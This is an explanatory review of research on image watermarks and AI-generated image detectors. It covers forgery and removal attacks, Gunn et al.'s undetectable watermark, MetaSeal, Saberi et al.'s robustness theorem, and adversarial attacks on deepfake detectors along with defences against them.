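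Later work has produced mixed results on forging watermarks with a substitute classifier, where the attacker searches for changes that make an unmarked image look marked. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, set each detector to a false-alarm rate of 1% and found that this attack raised the rate substantially for Tree-Ring and StegaStamp. The *WAVES* team could not add a Tree-Ring watermark even with their largest changes. They explain that their attack disturbed much of the latent space, including the watermark pattern, which is enough to remove a watermark but not to forge one, because forgery requires writing the right pattern.

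The two teams may have forged different versions of Tree-Ring. Gunn and colleagues describe its rings as set to zero, which should be easier to imitate than the random values its designers preferred. The *WAVES* threshold was also ten times stricter.

Zhou and colleagues describe another forgery method, in which attackers average the differences between many marked images and their originals, then add the result to a new picture. This works best when a watermark adds much the same pattern to every image.

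### Hiding the pattern from a classifier

Gunn and colleagues designed a watermark that a substitute classifier should not be able to learn to detect. They call it undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell marked images from unmarked ones without the key, however many it requests. Like Tree-Ring, the watermark is embedded in the generator's starting noise, which in this scheme is a list of 16,384 random numbers. The scheme sets only the sign of each number and leaves its size random.

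The key lists about 16,000 groups of three positions in the starting noise and specifies, for each group, whether the signs at those positions should multiply to plus or minus one. The generator picks signs that satisfy most of these conditions, but the signs look random to anyone without the key. The detector recovers the starting noise from an image and, in simplified terms, uses the key to count how many conditions hold. In an unmarked image, about half hold by chance. If an attack flips a fifth of the signs in a marked image, about 60% still hold, and with so many groups, even 52% would almost never occur by chance.

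Gunn and colleagues took the type of network that Saberi et al. had used and trained it on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images. It eventually memorized the training images but scored 50% on new ones, the same as guessing. For every other watermark they tested, including Tree-Ring and StegaStamp, the network learned to recognize marked images perfectly. Switching at random between ten keys did not prevent this, so companies may not be able to protect an ordinary watermark by rotating keys.

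In the removal tests, no attack reduced detection below 99% while keeping the images' FID under 70. FID measures how far a batch of images has drifted from a reference batch, and lower is better. Heavy JPEG compression reduced detection to 94% but blurred the images. Attacks through the generator's autoencoder were stronger, though even a mild one that left detection above 95% caused damage noticeable on close inspection. StegaStamp resisted the autoencoder attacks better when they degraded the images more. Hiding the pattern prevents an attacker from targeting it, but large enough errors in the recovered noise will still destroy it, as they do with Tree-Ring.

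Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee rests on the assumed difficulty of a problem called learning parity with noise, and that their experiments used settings outside the range the proof covers. They advise against using this version where undetectability is critical. Larger groups of positions hide the pattern better but make the watermark more fragile. Groups of two would make it harder to remove, but fast methods can detect that version without the key.

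In the spoofing test, the attack that had raised false alarms for Tree-Ring and StegaStamp had no effect on the undetectable watermark. This follows from the design, because an attacker cannot learn to imitate the watermark from a classifier that cannot recognize it. But undetectability alone does not rule out spoofing by blending marked noise into a photograph, because the attacker can copy the signal without recognizing it. Gunn and colleagues say that combining their method with an existing cryptographic technique would provably protect against spoofing, but they did not test that combination.

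### Tying the watermark to the picture

Copying works because most watermarks are valid in any image. Zhou and colleagues instead make the watermark depend on what the image shows. In their system, MetaSeal, a captioning model describes the image, and the owner signs the description with a private key. The system turns the description and signature into a QR code and hides it in the image with a neural network that can also run in reverse to extract the code. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature.

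Suppose an attacker gets MetaSeal to mark an image of noise and transfers the code intact to a photograph of a politician. The signature is still genuine, but it covers a description of the noise, and the attacker can't sign a new description without the private key.

The protection works only if someone compares the description with the image. MetaSeal's formal definition of verification requires only that the signature match the extracted description, and Zhou and colleagues call a comparison with the image "supplementary". Without that comparison, a successfully copied code would pass. Even with it, a vague caption such as "a man standing at a podium" would fit many photographs, including some the owner never produced. A more detailed caption would be harder to reuse but more likely to stop matching after harmless edits.

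A signature must also be recovered exactly, whereas an ordinary watermark detector can tolerate some wrong bits. MetaSeal recovered its codes perfectly from unaltered test images. Zhou and colleagues trained it to withstand noise and JPEG compression, but they did not design it to survive a determined attempt at removal. They accept this because they consider a missing attribution much less harmful than a false one. A company that also wants to catch people passing off AI images as real would need a second watermark.

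## Why noise-tolerant deepfake classifiers lose accuracy

Saberi and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how accurate a deepfake classifier can be if its output stays the same under random noise. They attack watermarks but not deepfake classifiers, and train several classifiers to illustrate the limit.

### What the theorem says

A classifier bases its verdict on an image's latent representation, written $\phi(x)$ for an image $x$. Saberi and colleagues add random noise of size $\sigma$ to this representation and check whether the verdict changes. They call a detector $D$ $(\sigma, \alpha)$-robust if

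$$\mathbb{P}\left[D(\tilde{\phi}) = k \mid D(\phi(x)) = k\right] \geq 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\tilde{\phi}$ is the noisy representation and $k$ is the verdict, 1 for fake and 0 for real. The condition must hold for both verdicts, and for real and fake images separately. With $\alpha = 0.01$, noise may overturn at most one verdict in a hundred. The verdicts don't have to be correct, so a useless detector that calls every image real is perfectly robust.

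Theorem 2 puts a ceiling on the AUROC of such a detector:

$$\text{AUROC}(D) \leq \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\psi - \frac{\psi^2}{2}\right) + \frac{1 + 2\alpha - 2\alpha^2}{2(1-\alpha)}, \qquad \psi = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mathsf{W}}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\mathsf{W}$ is the Wasserstein distance between real and fake images in the latent space, and the formula for $\psi$ assumes Gaussian noise.

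Noise makes the real and fake images overlap. As in the watermark proof, the total variation between the two noisy groups is at most $\psi$, so no detector can separate them by more than $\psi$. A robust detector gives nearly the same results with and without noise, so when $\psi$ is small, it can't separate the clean images well either.

Suppose the detector, at a single threshold, flags a share $p$ of fake images and a share $q$ of real ones. After the noise, it still flags at least $(1-\alpha)p$ of the fakes and at most $q + \alpha(1-q)$ of the real images. The two shares after the noise can differ by at most $\psi$, so $p - q$ is at most $(\psi + \alpha)/(1-\alpha)$. Theorem 2 applies the same reasoning to the whole ROC curve.

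The table gives both limits for $\alpha = 0.01$. The figures come from putting values into the formulas and do not appear in the paper. The last column assumes equal numbers of real and fake images.

| $\mathsf{W}/\sigma$ | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible accuracy at one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 85% |
| 4 | no limit (formula exceeds 1) | 99% |

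The AUROC ceiling falls if the detector tolerates more noise or if fakes become more like real images. It disappears once $\mathsf{W}$ is about 2.6 times $\sigma$. The ceiling also depends heavily on $\alpha$. If noise may change one classification in ten, the ceiling is already about 1 at $\mathsf{W}/\sigma = 1$, so the theorem only restricts detectors whose classifications almost never change under noise.

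Another problem is that the definition describes a detector with one threshold, but the theorem concerns the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. The proof therefore needs the verdicts to be stable at every threshold. This is a strong requirement, because at a very strict threshold the few flagged images may score only just above it, and noise would push many of them back below. The single-threshold limit in the last column avoids this problem.

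### The experiment with swapped faces

Saberi and colleagues tested the idea on FaceForensics++, a collection of 1,000 videos and manipulated versions of them. They used two kinds of face swap, one made with conventional computer graphics (FaceSwap) and one with a learned model (DeepFakes). They took five random frames from each video and cropped them to the face. This gave roughly 7,800 training images and 2,900 test images for each kind of swap, and no person appeared in both sets.

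Saberi et al. started from two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16. They froze the early layers and used their output as $\phi$. They then added noise with a standard deviation from 0 to 20 to that output and trained the remaining layers on it. To measure each detector's tolerance, they found how much noise it took to change 1% of its predictions, using ten noise samples per image. Training with more noise made the detectors more tolerant, and over five trials the AUROC fell as tolerance rose.

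The theorem predicts this pattern, but it would probably have appeared anyway, because heavy noise hides faint traces of manipulation and leaves a network trained on noisy inputs with less to learn from. To show that the theorem's limit was responsible, Saberi and colleagues would need to estimate $\mathsf{W}$ and compare each detector with its ceiling. They report no such estimate.

The AUROC limit may well have been too high to matter. A middle layer of ResNet-18 outputs more than 50,000 numbers for an image of this size. If real and fake faces differed by just 0.1 in each number, the distance between them would be about 22, and the limit would only start to apply when $\sigma$ passed about 9. The true distance could be smaller or larger.

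### Random noise is not an attacker

A detector can meet the paper's definition of robustness and still be easy to fool. The definition covers random noise, which rarely points in a direction that changes the detector's output, whereas an attacker looks for such a direction. The noise is also added to the latent representation, not to the image. Saberi and colleagues searched for changes to face images that would shift ResNet-18's representation by a chosen amount, and found that small changes to the image could cause large shifts. A detector's tolerance to a given $\sigma$ is therefore not enough to determine how large a change to the image it can withstand.

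The theorem also doesn't rule out classifiers that are both accurate and robust. $\mathsf{W}$ depends on the representation, so a network that moves real and fake images further apart relative to the noise raises the limit on its accuracy. Multiplying every number in the representation by ten doesn't help, because the same tolerance then corresponds to ten times the $\sigma$. Finding a representation that separates real and fake images will presumably get harder as fakes improve, but the theorem doesn't show how much harder.

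### How current detectors hold up

Attacks on actual detectors provide the evidence that classifiers are easy to fool. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, attacked four research detectors on 1,500 images, half of them real. They changed each colour value by at most 8/255, without using the internals of the detector under attack. The average AUROC was 0.875 without an attack, 0.488 with changes designed to fool one other detector, and 0.000 with changes designed to fool all three others, using random resizing during the search. As in the substitute attack on Tree-Ring, they altered both real and fake images, which helps explain how the ranking could reverse completely.

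Sharing the attacked images online would not have undone the attack's effect. Shrinking them to 75% of their size and compressing them, roughly as social networks do, still left the AUROC at only 0.015. Much harsher processing raised it to 0.282, but the same processing cut the AUROC on unattacked images to 0.666.

The attacker had an advantage in these tests because all four detectors were trained on the same set of images. HIVE, a commercial detector whose workings are secret, is a better guide to what an outsider could do. On 200 images, the attack reduced HIVE's AUROC from 0.989 to 0.766. HIVE still ranked most fakes above most real images, but at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of fakes it caught fell from 99% to 30%. HIVE's staff confirmed the results.

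Some detectors work without training a classifier. They pass an image through a generator's autoencoder and measure how much it changes. The generator's own pictures barely change, while real photographs change more, so a small reconstruction error suggests a fake. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, increased this error by making small changes to fakes. Changes of 3/255 or 4/255 generally lowered the AUROC of three such detectors to 0.5 or below.

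The attacker doesn't need to know which detector is in use, because all three rely on the same principle. Anyone who makes a fake with an open model already has its autoencoder, and changes designed for one autoencoder also worked against others. Light compression helped the detectors slightly but didn't restore their accuracy. The tests used only 300 fakes and 100 real photographs, and Demchenko and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may work less well on images from closed models. The more effective of their two attacks was also more visible.

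One detector can use an additional check that may offer some defence. It measures how well a diffusion model denoises the image's latent representation. This check became more accurate as the changes to the image grew, because they made the fakes look less like the model's output. It helped considerably against the weaker attack but much less against the stronger one.

*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in three reconstruction-based detectors across four generators. Attacks with full access degraded all three detectors, and attacks built for one detector also worked on others.

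### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Mavali and colleagues also tried to defend UnivFD, one of their four detectors. UnivFD uses a single trained layer on top of CLIP, a general-purpose image encoder. They replaced CLIP with versions that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial changes of up to 2/255 or 4/255, and retrained only the top layer. The table shows the AUROC with no attack and under their strongest attack.

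| Encoder | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.914 | 0.001 |
| Robust to 2/255 | 0.883 | 0.605 |
| Robust to 4/255 | 0.844 | 0.722 |

The detector did worse on unattacked images as its encoder became more robust. Saberi and colleagues describe this kind of trade-off, but their Theorem 2 doesn't predict these numbers, because the defence changes the representation and the attack isn't random. Losing 0.07 of AUROC to avoid total failure is worthwhile if attacks are common. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the most robust version caught only 30% of fakes under attack. The attack was built from other detectors, and one aimed at the robust encoder itself might do better.

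Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, found that adversarial training barely reduced accuracy. They trained five face-swap detectors on FaceForensics++ and made a fifth of the training images adversarial. The detectors' average AUROC on clean images was between 0.943 and 0.955, depending on the training strategy, compared with 0.954 for ordinary training. With the best strategy, attacks built on the same type of network as the detector succeeded 16% of the time, down from 86%.

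This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because a detector that is well below the theorem's upper bound can become more robust without losing accuracy. The test was also easier than it sounds, because Serrano and colleagues built the attacks on the original detectors and then tried them on the retrained ones, so no attack targeted the retrained detectors directly. On a second collection of face swaps, the best retraining strategy reduced the attacks' success rate only from 53% to 48%, and another raised it to 66%.

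Other defences have similar gaps in their testing. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) report that adversarial training works well and that adding a diffusion model's reconstruction errors improves robustness further, though attackers can also target those errors. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses the relationships between textures in different parts of an image. It detected 88.1% of fakes under adversarial attacks. Their paper, *Ghosts Beneath Textures*, considers only attackers who develop their attacks on other detectors, and limits its claims to the attacks it tested.

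### Classifiers compared with watermarks

*AI-generated Image Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared three research classifiers with four watermark detectors on four collections of images, each from a different generator. The watermark detectors were at least 99% accurate on unaltered images. The best classifier averaged 96.5%, even though it had trained on images from the same collection it was tested on. When the classifiers were tested on a collection they had not trained on, their average accuracy was 29% lower, and one classifier's accuracy fell from 99% to 58%. Watermark detectors don't have this problem because they look for a known signal instead of the patterns a generator leaves in its images.

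Ordinary image processing also lowered the classifiers' accuracy more than that of the StegaStamp watermark. After fairly heavy JPEG compression, the best classifier was 88% accurate, while a version of StegaStamp that takes the median result over 100 noisy copies of the image was still 100% accurate. With strong random noise, the accuracy of two commercial detectors on 200 images fell, from 100% to 88% for HIVE and from 80% to 57% for Illuminarty, while StegaStamp's stayed at 100%. Other watermarks were less accurate under the heaviest compression, at 88% for Tree-Ring and 72% for Stable Signature.

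Attackers with full access defeated every detector they tried. They needed only tiny changes in colour values to make all fakes pass as real, up to 0.3% of the range for the best classifier and 1% for the StegaStamp variant. The StegaStamp variant's advantage was more useful against attackers who could only submit images and see the results. These attackers fooled the best classifier without visibly harming the image, but couldn't forge a watermark without badly degrading it.

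Guo and colleagues recommend watermarks wherever both methods are available. But their benchmark favours watermarks in one respect, because it leaves out the two removal attacks that Saberi and colleagues used, diffusion purification and substitute classifiers trained on marked samples. They also left Tree-Ring out of the adversarial tests because its detector took too much computation to run. For AI-generated images that never had a watermark, such as older pictures and the output of open models whose users have turned watermarking off, Guo and colleagues recommend classifiers trained on many generators and on images with common distortions.
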